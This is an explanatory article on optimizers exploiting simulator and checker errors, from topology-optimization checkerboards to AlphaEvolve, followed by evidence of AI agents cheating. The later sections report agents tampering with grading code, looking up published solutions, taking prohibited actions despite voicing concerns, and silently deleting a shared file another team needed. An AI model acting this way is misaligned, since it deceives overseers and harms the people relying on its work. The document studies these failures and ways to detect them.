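With p = 3, an element of density 0.5 uses half the material of a solid element but provides only an eighth of its stiffness, so the optimizer can lower the compliance by concentrating material in fewer elements. Because densities can change gradually, the program can also compute the slope of the compliance with respect to each one. It then uses these slopes to move material to where it should reduce compliance the most.

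### Why the checkerboard seemed stiff

Researchers once believed that checkerboards were some kind of optimal microstructure, according to the review *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization* (Sigmund and Petersson, 1998). In *Checkerboard patterns in layout optimization*, Díaz and Sigmund (1995) compared the computed stiffness of a checkerboard with that of evenly spread material and concluded that the checkerboard's was artificially high.

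A short calculation gives the size of the error for four-node elements. Suppose that a large checkerboard stretches evenly. Each solid element pulls on its nodes, with equal and opposite forces at opposite corners. Two solid elements meet at every interior node, and they lie diagonally across from each other, so their forces cancel. The pattern is therefore in balance without any further deformation. The solid half stores as much energy as it would in a solid sheet and the empty half stores none, so the checkerboard has exactly half the stiffness of solid material. Evenly spread material of density 0.5 does worse whenever p is greater than 1:

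| Exponent p | Stiffness of even material, relative to solid | Computed stiffness of checkerboard, relative to solid | Checkerboard's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | None |
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 2 times |
| 3 | 12.5% | 50% | 4 times |

No real pattern with the same amount of material could match the checkerboard's computed stiffness. Parallel bars that fill half the area keep half the solid's stiffness along their length but almost none perpendicular to it. The resistance to stretching of a half-empty pattern that is equally stiff in all directions cannot exceed a quarter of the solid's.

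Real squares that met only at their corners would perform far worse than the simulated ones. A corner has no area, so any force through it would cause extreme stress and crush or tear the material. Even if the corners held, they would act as hinges, so neighboring squares under compression could turn in opposite directions and fold the sheet up. Simulations with four-node elements don't show the damage at the corners because displacement in these elements varies linearly along each edge, which rules out sharp local deformation.

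This calculation does not depend on element size, so repeating the optimization on a finer mesh can just produce a finer checkerboard. A refinement test has to keep the design fixed and divide each of its squares into several elements.

### Following the slope of the error

Sims's swimmers needed a chance mutation to discover that twitching paid. Topology optimization follows gradients, and Chen and Fidkowski (2019), in *Output-based mesh adaptation for multifidelity PDE-constrained optimization*, give the relation that makes this risky:

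slope of computed score = slope of real score + slope of numerical error

The optimizer follows the sum, so it can move directly toward a favorable error and adjust thousands of elements at once. This makes checkerboards much easier to reproduce than most exploits by evolved creatures. *HoneyTop90* (2022) reports that a widely used 88-line program, run with its filter switched off, produced checkerboards in a standard beam problem on meshes of 90 × 30 and 180 × 60 square elements.

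Sigmund and Petersson also discuss mesh dependence, which has a different cause from checkerboards. When they solved the same beam problem with 5,400 elements instead of 600, they got a different structure with many more thin members. This comes from the mathematical problem rather than the computation. Dividing the same material among more, smaller holes generally makes a part stiffer, so there is always a better design with finer detail. The thin members would really be stiff according to the equations, although they might be impossible to manufacture.

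The other problem is local minima, which are designs that no small change improves even though a better design exists. Small changes in the starting design or settings can lead to very different results. Engineers often start with an easier version of the problem, such as one with a low p, and raise p gradually. This tends to give better designs but does not guarantee the best one.

### What each remedy costs

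| Remedy | Main cost | Does it correct the false stiffness? |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth the final picture | Hides the problem | No |
| Use elements with 8 or 9 nodes | Much more computing time | Partly |
| Use hexagonal elements | Requires a different mesh | Avoids it, since neighbors share whole edges |
| Average over neighbors (filter) | Loss of fine detail | No, but steers the optimizer away |
| Limit the total length of edges | Trial and error to find a suitable limit | No, but restricts the pattern |
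| Limit how fast density can change | Up to two extra constraints per element | No, but restricts the pattern |

Elements with more nodes address the cause because they can represent more complicated deformations. But with SIMP they prevent checkerboards only if p is small enough, below 2.29 in one example from Díaz and Sigmund. At p = 2.29, material of density 0.5 has 20% of the solid's stiffness. If the example used that density, the checkerboard still had about a fifth of the solid's stiffness with these elements, and at p = 3 it would still be stiffer than uniform material of the same density.

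The filter that Sigmund introduced in 1994 needs less computation. It replaces each element's slope with a weighted average over all elements within a fixed radius, and the weight falls linearly with distance. If the radius is 1.5 element widths, the element itself has 39% of the weight and its eight neighbors have the rest, before a further weighting by density. A solid element and the empty one beside it then receive similar slopes, so the optimizer is unlikely to increase the difference between their densities.

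The filter does not change the stiffness calculation, so if an engineer entered a checkerboard by hand, the program would still overestimate its stiffness. The filter also prevents the optimizer from producing members much thinner than the filter radius. This minimum feature size is often useful because machine tools also have trouble making very thin members. If the radius stays fixed in millimeters as the mesh becomes finer, the filter also prevents mesh dependence in practice.

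In 1998 this filter had no mathematical justification. For a related filter that averages densities instead of slopes, Bourdin proved in *Filters in topology optimization* (2001) that an optimal design exists and that finite element solutions converge. *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem* (2022) notes that such convergence arguments do not guarantee that a fine enough mesh can approximate every isolated local minimum.

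Filters are now standard. Tosca, a commercial optimization program, has one built in. Its manual, SIMULIA's *Settings of the Mesh Filter*, states that a checkerboard is not a valid design. *Modular-topology optimization of structures and mechanisms with free material design and clustering* (2021) says four-node elements are still the most widely used in the field. Engineers have mostly kept the element that causes the error and used filters to stop the optimizer from exploiting it. This works well for checkerboards because their cause and appearance are well known in the field, but a new method can bring the error back in another form.

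### The error returns inside the elements

Multiresolution topology optimization divides each element into many small cells, each with its own density. The program can then draw fine details while computing deformation on a coarse mesh. This can be about 3 times as fast as the traditional method in two dimensions and 30 times as fast in three.

In *QR-patterns* (2018), Gupta, Langelaar and van Keulen studied the artifacts that this method can produce, which look like QR codes. They optimized a beam fixed at one end, using 20 × 10 elements with 16 cells each and no filter. Some pieces of material in the resulting beam were partly or completely disconnected. The beam's compliance, calculated on a finer mesh, was almost three million times the value the optimizer had used.

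This error has a cause similar to that of checkerboards. The program describes displacement inside each element with a smooth polynomial. When a load pulls two disconnected pieces apart, displacement changes abruptly across the gap, which the polynomial cannot represent. The simulated gap therefore resists the load as if it contained material. In tests with a single element, the program overestimated stiffness by a factor of 10⁸.

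Higher-degree polynomials reduce the error, but narrow gaps need very high degrees. Degree 4 was enough for a gap that filled 90% of the element's height, but even degree 12 was inadequate for one that filled 10%.

Filters help only if they are strong enough, and a weak filter can increase the error it is supposed to prevent. In one test, half of the element was empty, and polynomials of degree 8 could represent the gap without a filter. A filter with a radius of 3.6 cells narrowed the gap to a single cell, which even degree 12 could not represent. Radii of 5 and 7 cells filled the gap with intermediate material, which made low-degree polynomials accurate.

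The right filter radius depends on the design, the load and the polynomial, so Gupta and colleagues suggest choosing it with tests on one element, which need little computation. For one setup, these tests gave a radius of 2.6 cells. The beam optimized with that filter had a computed compliance within 2% of the fine-mesh value, although the filter blurred the beam's edges.

A follow-up paper, *Design and analysis adaptivity in multi-resolution topology optimization* (Gupta, van Keulen and Langelaar, 2018), describes a method that raises the polynomial degree or changes the design resolution locally, guided partly by estimates of the analysis error. The method suppressed the artifacts without losing fine detail. Unlike a filter, it makes the calculation more accurate in the places where an optimizer could exploit its errors.

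### Shock waves that return on a finer mesh

Aircraft designers face a similar problem with airflow. Near the speed of sound, a shock wave can form above a wing, abruptly raising the pressure and increasing drag. A good wing shape weakens the shock, but a coarse simulation mesh can also blur it.

In *Monolithic p-Adaptive High-Order Aerodynamic Shape Optimization* (2025), Coppeans, Fidkowski and Martins minimized the drag of a wing section at 73% of the speed of sound while keeping its lift fixed. They ran the optimization separately on three meshes, then recomputed the drag of each resulting shape on a mesh of 291,840 elements. Drag is given in counts, where one count is a drag coefficient of 0.0001.

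| Elements used for optimization | Drag during optimization | Drag on the finest mesh |
|---|---|---|
| 4,560 | 134.5 | 112.2 |
| 18,240 | 111.0 | 106.9 |
| 72,960 | 105.9 | 105.2 |

Coppeans and colleagues write that the optimizer "exploits discretization errors to smooth out the shock" instead of changing the shape. The shocks reappeared on the finest mesh, and the shape optimized on the coarsest mesh had almost 7% more drag than the one optimized on the 72,960-element mesh.

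None of these scores looked suspiciously high. Coarse meshes add artificial drag, so every shape performed better on the finest mesh than during optimization. The harm was that the optimizer chose the wrong shape, which a search for suspiciously high scores would have missed.

Numerical error can make a gradient optimizer stop at a false optimum, even one with a poor score. Chen and Fidkowski show this with a simple flow equation and one design variable, whose best value is 3.8. On an evenly spaced mesh, an optimizer that started at 40 settled at 44.6, a local minimum created entirely by numerical error. The computed objective there was −0.50, while the true minimum is −1.56. When they rearranged the mesh to reduce the error, without adding unknowns, the optimizer reached 3.8 from the same start.

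Coppeans and colleagues applied the same idea to the wing section. Their program estimates how much each element's error affects the drag and the constraints, and refines the worst elements as the optimization proceeds. With a second flow solver, it took 21 hours to find a shape whose drag was within 0.04 counts of the result from a uniformly accurate calculation, which took 40 hours. A calculation on a fixed mesh of about the same final size took under 8 hours, but its shape had about one count more drag.

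### Designs from neural networks

Some newer programs use neural networks to predict a finished structure, which avoids much of the repeated stiffness calculation, but their designs can also have disconnected parts. *Latent Space Diffusion for Topology Optimization* (2025) reports floating material in 7.4% of its network's designs. The compliance was wrong by more than 30% in 6.2% of its designs, compared with 2.6% of those from an earlier network, TopoDiff. *eCNNTO* (2026) shows a structure from another earlier network, DLTOP, with both isolated pieces and parts that touch only at corners.

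These faults look like checkerboards but usually have another cause. DLTOP predicted each element's density without considering its neighbors, so errors near an edge could break a connection. DLTOP was not exploiting false stiffness, and an accurate calculation would generally give a broken structure a poor score. The remedies therefore aim to keep the structure connected. *eCNNTO* processes neighboring elements together. *Physics-Informed Transformer for Real-Time High-Fidelity Topology Optimization* (2026) adds a training penalty for material disconnected from the main structure, and *Censored Sampling for Topology Design* (2025) steers TopoDiff with a model trained on human labels of such faults.

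A program that generates many designs and keeps the one with the best computed score could again exploit numerical errors. *Trajectory-Aware Flow Matching for Topology Optimisation* (2026) removes clearly invalid samples by inspection, recomputes the compliance of the rest and reports the lowest. Some samples score better than the reference designs from a conventional optimizer. To guard against numerical artifacts, the paper also checks how much material the samples use and how closely they resemble the references. Recomputing the best design's compliance on a finer mesh would be a more direct check.

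Language models can also run a conventional optimizer, which can still produce checkerboards. In *Self-Refining Topology Optimization via an LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework* (2026), one run produced a checkerboard because the filter radius was too small. An agent assigned to criticize the results recognized the pattern in an image of the design and had the radius increased. The fault was not visible in the optimization's text log. The paper suggests that the agent's success depends on how well its training data covers a problem. Checkerboards have been in the literature for decades, but an artifact that nobody has described yet would be harder for the agent to recognize.

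## Language-model systems that search against numerical checks

A language model can run a conventional optimizer, or it can take the place of random mutation in an evolutionary algorithm. In the second case, the model writes a program that produces a design, a numerical check scores the design, and the model revises the program to raise the score. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works this way. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes its use on 67 mathematical problems. In some cases, AlphaEvolve exploited errors in the checking programs instead of solving the problem.

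These checkers are mathematical programs with no simulated bodies, forces or time steps. Like physics engines, though, they replace continuous quantities with a finite number of samples, stored with finite precision, so a search can exploit their errors in the same way.

### How AlphaEvolve searches

The user supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which gives each candidate a score. AlphaEvolve then repeats three steps:

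1. It selects some of the better programs so far and asks a language model to modify them, taking into account any advice from the user.
2. The evaluator runs the new programs and scores them.
3. The best of them become material for the next round.

To find good mathematical objects, the researchers mostly used a "search mode", in which each program is itself a search procedure. Each program has a fixed time, for example 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and is scored on the best object it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore lead to tests of millions of candidates. The model writes new search strategies, and the fast search then finds the highest scores each strategy can reach, including any that come from errors in the checker.

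### A function that fits between the samples

The first problem the researchers tried asks how much a function f must overlap with shifted copies of itself. The score is

score = smallest value of ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx, for shifts t from 0 to 1, divided by (∫ |f(x)| dx)²

Mathematicians had already proved that no function can score above 0.411. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve, which was free to propose any function, always eventually proposed a highly irregular one that exploited their numerical integration and received a score above this limit.

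They do not describe the function, but a made-up example shows how sampling can cause such an error. Suppose that a checker computes the integrals exactly but tests only shifts that are multiples of 0.01. Let f be a comb with 201 teeth spaced 0.01 apart, each 1 high and 0.0001 wide. Its total area is 0.0201. At every tested shift, at least 101 teeth line up with other teeth, so the overlap is at least 0.0101. The computed score is

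0.0101 / 0.0201² = 25

This is about 60 times the proven maximum. At a shift of 0.005, no teeth line up, so the true score is zero. Sampling inside the integrals can leave similar gaps.

Testing twice as many shifts would expose this comb, but the search could then find a finer one. Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only bounded step functions with a fixed step width. This would make the check exact, because the integrals become sums and the overlap changes linearly between shifts that are multiples of the step width, so the smallest value must occur at one of those shifts. They did not rerun this problem, but the same restriction had helped them improve the published bounds on several related problems.

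### Straight lines below a curve

Another checker made errors between points that were themselves correct. The problem was to find how few triangles a large graph can contain if it has a given share of all possible edges. A graph is a set of nodes with edges joining some of the pairs. The mathematician Alexander Razborov had already found the answer, so the problem served as a test.

AlphaEvolve had to produce 100 graphs. The checker plotted each one by its share of edges and its share of triangles, joined the plotted points with straight lines, and rewarded a small area below the lines. AlphaEvolve achieved an area smaller than the true minimum. The true curve bulges upward in places, so a straight line between two points on it can pass below it. Razborov's formula gives the size of the error for one such stretch:

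| Share of possible edges | Smallest possible share of triangles | Value on the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 7/12 | 0.119 | 0.111 |
| 2/3 | 0.222 | 0.222 |

AlphaEvolve spaced its graphs so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible. Checkerboards appear stiffer than they are for a similar reason, because four-node elements also interpolate between their corners.

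To repair the checker, the researchers drew a horizontal line to the left of each plotted point and a line with a slope of 3 to the right. By a simple theorem, the true curve never rises above these lines, so the area below them is at least the true area. The score still contains an error, but the error now always makes the candidate's score worse, so the search gains nothing by enlarging it. With this checker, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve.

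The researchers noticed the fault because they knew the smallest possible area. On an unsolved problem, they could have mistaken an area that was slightly too small for a discovery.

### Exact arithmetic and other safeguards

For several other problems, Georgiev and colleagues protected the checker against numerical faults, but they don't report that AlphaEvolve had exploited each fault first.

| Problem | Numerical risk | Safeguard |
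|---|---|---|
| Cylinders that all touch one another | Distances between nearly parallel cylinders are inaccurate | All contacts must lie in a cube of side 100 |
| Point sets that avoid certain convex polygons | Rounding can misjudge points that are almost in line | Reject very close points and very thin triangles |
| Points that lie on many lines | Rounding can't settle whether a point is exactly on a line | Whole-number coordinates and rational slopes |
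| Functions that must not turn negative beyond some point | Rounding can hide a change of sign | Rational arithmetic |
| A solid "sofa" moving around corners | Collisions between steps, accumulated errors | Very small steps and a guaranteed lower bound on volume |

Cylinders pose a risk similar to the problem PhysX had with triangles of almost no area, because the usual formula for the distance between two lines divides by a number that approaches zero as the lines become parallel.

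Rational arithmetic stores every number as a fraction of two whole numbers, which eliminates rounding, but it is slow, and a search runs its checker constantly. The researchers therefore compared a fast floating-point checker, which they call "leaky", with a slower rational one. Another option is interval arithmetic, which gives a lower and an upper limit for each result. Rounding can widen the gap between these limits, but the true value stays within them. Georgiev and colleagues suggest using Arb, an interval arithmetic library, to prove that an exact solution exists near an approximate one, but they leave this to future work.

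The sofa problem comes closest to a physics simulation. AlphaEvolve proposed a path through a corridor with two turns, and the checker removed every part of the solid that would have hit a wall. If the checker tested only a few positions along the path, a corner could pass through a wall between two tested positions, the same fault as tunnelling in a physics engine. The researchers estimate the volume of AlphaEvolve's best sofa at 1.84 and guarantee that it is at least 1.81. Even the guaranteed figure exceeds the estimated volume of the better of two earlier candidates, which is 1.77.

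### Solar panels that cast no shadow

There are still few detailed accounts of language-model systems exploiting a physics simulator. Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) give one in *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*. They used ERA (Empirical Research Assistance), a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and a tree search selects which versions to develop further. The program generated a three-dimensional arrangement of solar panels. An optics simulator then computed how much energy the panels would collect in Boston on June 21.

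Three-dimensional structures help when the sun is low. With the sun 20 degrees above the horizon, a flat panel intercepts only 34% of the light it would intercept if it faced the sun. A cube on the same base, with one side turned toward the sun, also intercepts light with that side:

0.34 + 0.94 = 1.28

This is almost four times as much as the flat panel. At six-minute intervals through the day, the simulator divides each panel into small cells and traces a ray from the center of each cell toward the sun. If the ray hits another panel, the cell is in shadow.

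The first searches produced extremely high scores in several ways:

| Exploit | What the simulation missed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Panels floating in midair | The need for support | Penalize panels not connected to the ground |
| Panels outside the permitted box | The limit on position | Score such designs as zero |
| Stacked panels and slivers less than a millimeter across | Shadows across tiny gaps | Patch not specified |

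Only the last exploit is clearly a numerical artifact. The floating panels scored about four times as high as a flat panel, and the optics behind that score may have been largely right. A real structure might hold the panels up with thin posts, but the simulator did not model gravity and the score did not require posts. The fix checks that each panel connects to the ground through a chain of shared corners. As described, it would accept a panel attached at a single corner, which is the kind of connection that makes real checkerboard structures weak.

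The stacked panels collected the same light more than once, which Brenner and colleagues attribute to a floating-point check that failed to detect solid surfaces across very small gaps. Ray tracers often ignore surfaces very close to the start of a ray so that rounding doesn't make a panel shade itself, and such a cutoff would fit the description. If panels within the cutoff don't shade one another, a stack of ten would collect ten times the sunlight that reaches it. An energy check would catch this, because a structure cannot absorb more direct sunlight than enters the space around it.

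Brenner and colleagues found the exploits by inspecting the high-scoring designs. A human expert worked with Antigravity, Google's coding agent, to separate real improvements from impossible ones. Antigravity then wrote a patch, and the team restarted the search. After the repairs, the best design with the same panel area as a human-designed open cube collected 2.9% more energy than the cube and roughly 2.3 times as much as a flat panel. The later searches tested about 200 candidates each, but Brenner and colleagues don't report what share of candidates used an exploit.

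### Other engineering tasks

In robotics, language models often write the reward function instead of the design. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents for physical tasks, describes systems in which a model writes this function as code, reinforcement learning uses it to train a simulated robot, and the model revises it based on the training statistics. A robot can raise its simulated score by overexerting its motors, so one system includes a safety instruction in the model's prompt.

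The survey also gives evidence that looking at the behavior helps. On simulated humanoid tasks, another language model rated how well the trained behavior matched the instruction. The average rating was 0.47 when the reward writer saw only statistics and 0.70 with a different method that also analyzed images of the behavior. These ratings do not distinguish simulator exploits from badly chosen rewards.

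*OWE-Bench* (2026) tested 14 models on long software and engineering design tasks and found attempts to cheat in 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%). Language models read every trial, and people checked each finding included in the count. In some attempts, programs meant to build a CAD model from parameters returned a stored public model instead. These scored little above the baseline, which was the score of such a copy. Agents also tampered with the grading code, but this never raised a score because the grader used its own clean copy.

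The benchmark counts an attempt only if the agent's commands show that it pursued the score without doing the intended work. It would not count an attempt in which the agent worked honestly but submitted a part whose computed strength came from a solver error. The 1.3% therefore measures a different problem from the one in the solar-panel search. Neither source covers structural, fluid or circuit simulators.

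*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a sequel to the collection by Lehman and colleagues, with 26 anecdotes from across machine learning. It concludes that large models trained on internet data have not removed these failures and can "supercharge" them. Like the earlier collection, it can't show how often the failures occur.

### Optimizers that can read the code

Sims's creatures found energy leaks through mutation and selection. A language model can also read the simulator's code and manual, so it can look for defects deliberately.

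One AlphaEvolve problem was to stack blocks so that they lean as far as possible over the edge of a table. The prompt disguised this well-known problem but described how the scoring function worked. The model inferred that the function would reject a stack exactly at the tipping point, so it moved the blocks back by twice the function's numerical tolerance. This solution was correct and left a sensible margin. The function accepted small violations of the balance rule elsewhere, which would have allowed a slightly longer overhang, but the solution did not use them.

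The same ability can help fix simulators. Before the solar-panel search, Antigravity read the simulator's code and found several small errors. In one, the program computed a reflected ray's refraction angle before updating the material's optical properties.

A language model that reads the simulator's code could exploit rare defects much more easily, because once it understood a defect, it might need only one candidate to trigger it. In PhysX 5.3.1, for example, it could find the constant that rejects small triangles and choose shapes that trigger false contacts.

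Selection for high scores is enough to explain the AlphaEvolve and solar-panel exploits, so neither required intent to target a check. Most evidence of agents targeting a check comes from computing tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) examines agents that come across an exploitable file or grading script while exploring their workspace normally. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that, in cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions but took them anyway.

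### How often agents cheat

In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan launched a public record of its tests of AI models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. It covers 20 models, including these:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
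| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). The rate differs by a factor of almost eight even among Google's models, so a general figure for "AI agents" would mean little.

The scenarios resemble engineering design only loosely. Faisal reports that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. An engineer could find such an action in the log, but an exploit in a design may consist only of a gap less than a millimeter wide, and the agent may not know that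 its score depends on that gap.

Reported cheating rates also depend heavily on the task and on how carefully attempts are checked. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity exercises from the Cybench benchmark. Without a warning, 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for published solutions. An earlier US government audit had found cheating in only 0.3% of Cybench logs. The two figures use different denominators and may cover different models, but they still show that a low reported rate can be weak evidence that cheating is rare.

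Kouremetis also tested whether instructions reduce cheating. The strictest prompt listed the prohibited actions and warned that cheating would mean failure. It lowered the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the test infrastructure.

An evolutionary search can turn a low rate into a likely exploit. If each candidate had an independent 0.8% chance of containing one, the chance of at least one among 200 candidates would be

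1 − 0.992²⁰⁰ = 80%

The search would then keep that candidate if it scored best, and show its program to the language model as an example to build on. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, found that seeing others cheat made agents more likely to cheat. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% did so after seeing an accepted cheat. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". Although the agents were not running evolutionary design searches, the result is a good reason to remove exploits from the population before restarting a search, instead of only giving them a low score.

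AISI uses a language model to review each agent's reasoning and actions, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because automated monitoring can miss cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants shortcuts in computing tasks so that a program, rather than a language model, can reliably detect when an agent takes one. Engineers could adapt this method for engineering design tasks by leaving a known defect in a copy of the simulator and counting how many of the agent's designs depend on it.

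## Designs optimized in simulation that worked when built

Optimizers don't always exploit simulator errors. On March 22, 2006, NASA launched three small satellites carrying an antenna that an evolutionary algorithm had designed in simulation. In 2022, researchers reported that neural networks trained only in simulation had controlled the plasma in a real fusion machine. Both teams assumed their simulators were wrong in places and allowed for those errors in the scoring and the search.

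### The Space Technology 5 antenna

The satellites belonged to Space Technology 5 (ST5), a mission to test miniature spacecraft. Each satellite was about half a meter across. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, describe the first evolved design, which had to meet these requirements:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
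| Gain, 40° to 80° from the antenna's axis | At least 0 dBic |
| VSWR when transmitting (8,470 MHz) | Below 1.2 |
| VSWR when receiving (7,209 MHz) | Below 1.5 |
| Height and diameter | Below 15.24 cm |
| Mass | Below 165 g |

A gain of 0 dBic means the antenna sends as much power in that direction as an ideal antenna that radiates circularly polarized waves equally in all directions. VSWR, the voltage standing wave ratio, measures how much of the signal bounces back where the cable meets the antenna. At a VSWR of 1.2, the antenna reflects 0.8% of the power, and at 1.5 it reflects 4%.

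The simulator was NEC4, the fourth version of the Numerical Electromagnetics Code. It divides the wires into short segments, solves for the currents in all the segments together, and computes the radiated field from those currents. The equations are linear and well established, and the problem involves no collisions.

During the search, Lohn and colleagues simulated each antenna on an infinite metal plane, because simulating the whole satellite, which is 13 to 15 wavelengths wide, takes a lot of computation. They then analyzed the designs on a finite plate with the shape and size of the satellite's top. An antenna that did well only because of the infinite plane would have failed this second check.

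They also restricted the search to antennas with four identical arms, a type they knew from earlier work. The algorithm evolved one arm and copied it three times.

The score was a penalty for the algorithm to minimize:

score = VSWR term × gain term × outlier term

Each term included a margin or a cap:

- The VSWR term counted any excess above 1.15 (transmitting) or 1.25 (receiving) three times, so the pressure to improve stayed strong until a design was safely inside the requirement. Below 1.1, further improvement earned nothing.
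- The gain term set a target of 0.5 dBic instead of the required 0, which is 12% more power. Lohn and colleagues describe the difference as headroom for errors in the simulation. Gain above the target earned nothing.
- The outlier term added a fixed penalty for every sampled direction in which the gain fell below about zero.

The caps work like the reward limit in the DeepMind Control Suite. A simulator error that produced an unrealistically high gain in one direction would not have improved the score.

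As another safeguard, the program evaluated each antenna several times, each time with small random changes to the joint angles and wire radii, and kept only the worst result. This was meant to allow for imprecise manufacturing, but it also works against numerical artifacts that depend on an exact shape. If an artifact improves the results of one in ten altered versions of an antenna, and the program runs five evaluations, the chance that it improves all five is 1 in 100,000.

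### From the test chamber to orbit

Lohn and colleagues built the best antenna from each of two algorithms and published measurements of one, ST5-3-10. They tested it at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, in a chamber whose walls absorb radio waves. They report that it met all the performance requirements, although the measured VSWR was slightly above the limits. They attribute this to a mismatch in the test equipment and predict that correcting it would bring the antenna within the limits. They compare the measured gain with the requirements, not with the simulated gain, so the test shows that the simulator's errors were small enough for the antenna to meet the gain requirements, but not how large they were.

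ST5-3-10 never flew. While the antenna was in qualification tests, the mission moved to a much lower orbit, which meant the antenna also needed a gain of at least −5 dBic within 40° of its axis. Four symmetrical arms radiate nothing along the axis, so Linden, Hornby and colleagues switched to a single arm. They also ruled out branching arms, which they had found hard to build precisely enough. The new score set each gain target 2 dB above the acceptable minimum, a margin of 58% in power, and tripled the penalty for any gain below the minimum.

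The group needed less than a month to modify the software and evolve the new antenna. The antenna passed its test in the Goddard chamber. In *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011) call it the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

The evolved antennas also compared well with a contractor's hand-designed antenna. On a mock-up of the satellite, two hand-designed antennas achieved an efficiency of 38%, one of each type achieved 80%, and two evolved antennas achieved 93%. The plotted measurements of the mixed pair come from a different evolved antenna than the one that flew, so these numbers are better evidence for the method than for the flight antenna. Linden and colleagues compare simulation with measurement more directly for an antenna they evolved for TDRS-C, a later communications satellite. They say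 the antenna's laboratory measurements "correspond well with simulation".

### A plasma controller trained in simulation

A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold a hot plasma inside a doughnut-shaped vessel. If the plasma is elongated, any small vertical displacement grows exponentially unless a controller corrects it. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained neural networks to control TCV, a research tokamak at the center. A network reads the magnetic sensors and sets the voltages of 19 coils ten thousand times per second.

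Their simulator, FGE, models the coils and vessel as electrical circuits and solves for the plasma shape at which magnetic force balances pressure. It represents the plasma's interior with simple curves rather than computing how heat and current spread there. The curves have two adjustable parameters, one for pressure and one for how strongly the current concentrates in the center.

Degrave and colleagues knew that FGE represents some plasma states poorly, so they trained the controller to stay away from them, a technique they call "learned-region avoidance". When the simulated plasma met certain conditions, the program ended the episode and gave a large negative reward. Because the episode ended as soon as the plasma entered a forbidden region, the controller couldn't exploit errors there. Perfect control earned 100 points per second, so a stop 0.4 seconds into a one-second episode also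 forfeited up to 60 more points. The same rule enforced the machine's operating limits, such as the maximum coil current.

The reward could also discourage a state without ending the episode. TCV's power supplies sometimes get stuck at zero current when a coil's current changes direction and the controller requests too little voltage. Degrave and colleagues used the reward to discourage currents near zero, and the controller learned to raise the voltage when a current had to cross zero. These rules only work for problems that someone already knows about, so the controller could still have exploited an unnoticed error elsewhere in the simulator.

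To cover some of the remaining uncertainty, the program drew random values for the plasma's resistance, pressure and current distribution at the start of each episode, from ranges based on TCV experiments. The controller did not receive these values, so it had to learn to work across the full ranges. The simulation also included sensor noise and delays fitted to the real machine.

The controllers then ran on TCV without further training. A conventional controller formed each plasma, and the trained controller took over at a preset time. The researchers considered errors of up to 5 kA in plasma current and 2 cm in shape reasonable.

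| Experiment on TCV | Typical error in current (kA) | Typical error in shape (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic test of position and shape | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Highly elongated plasma | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Shape proposed for ITER, with extra heating | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Negative triangularity | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| "Snowflake" | 0.50 | 0.65 |

All five results are within both limits. But the shape errors are not fully independent of the simulator. Nobody can measure the plasma's boundary directly, so the researchers reconstructed it from magnetic measurements with a program that assumes the same force balance as FGE. Such reconstructions usually agree with camera images to about 1 cm, which makes a large hidden error unlikely.

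When Degrave and colleagues asked only for a steady plasma position and current, one controller made the plasma rounder, a physically real shortcut that removed the vertical instability altogether. They also warn that a more powerful network with a memory might adapt too closely to the simulator and then fail on the TCV tokamak. The networks they deployed were small and had no memory, partly because each calculation had to finish within 50 microseconds.

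The controllers learned to avoid disruptions, which are sudden losses of the plasma, but training cannot guarantee this. For a machine that cannot tolerate disruptions, Degrave and colleagues recommend a separate protection system, such as a simpler backup controller.

### Later work on tokamaks

In 2026 a learned controller ran on a second type of machine, a spherical tokamak operated by the Chinese company ENN. Xing, Ma and colleagues trained a network to keep the plasma at the right height (*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, 2026). Of 251 recent discharges on the machine, 95 had ended in a disruption, and vertical movement caused 77% of these disruptions.

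The learned controller took over in more than ten discharges and kept the plasma stable whenever it was in control. In seven discharges the researchers selected as representative, the average error was typically 1 to 5 mm. The existing controller was about as accurate but drove the coil harder.

Xing and colleagues did not rely on the simulator being exactly right. They added a correction outside the network:

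command = network's output + constant × sum of past errors

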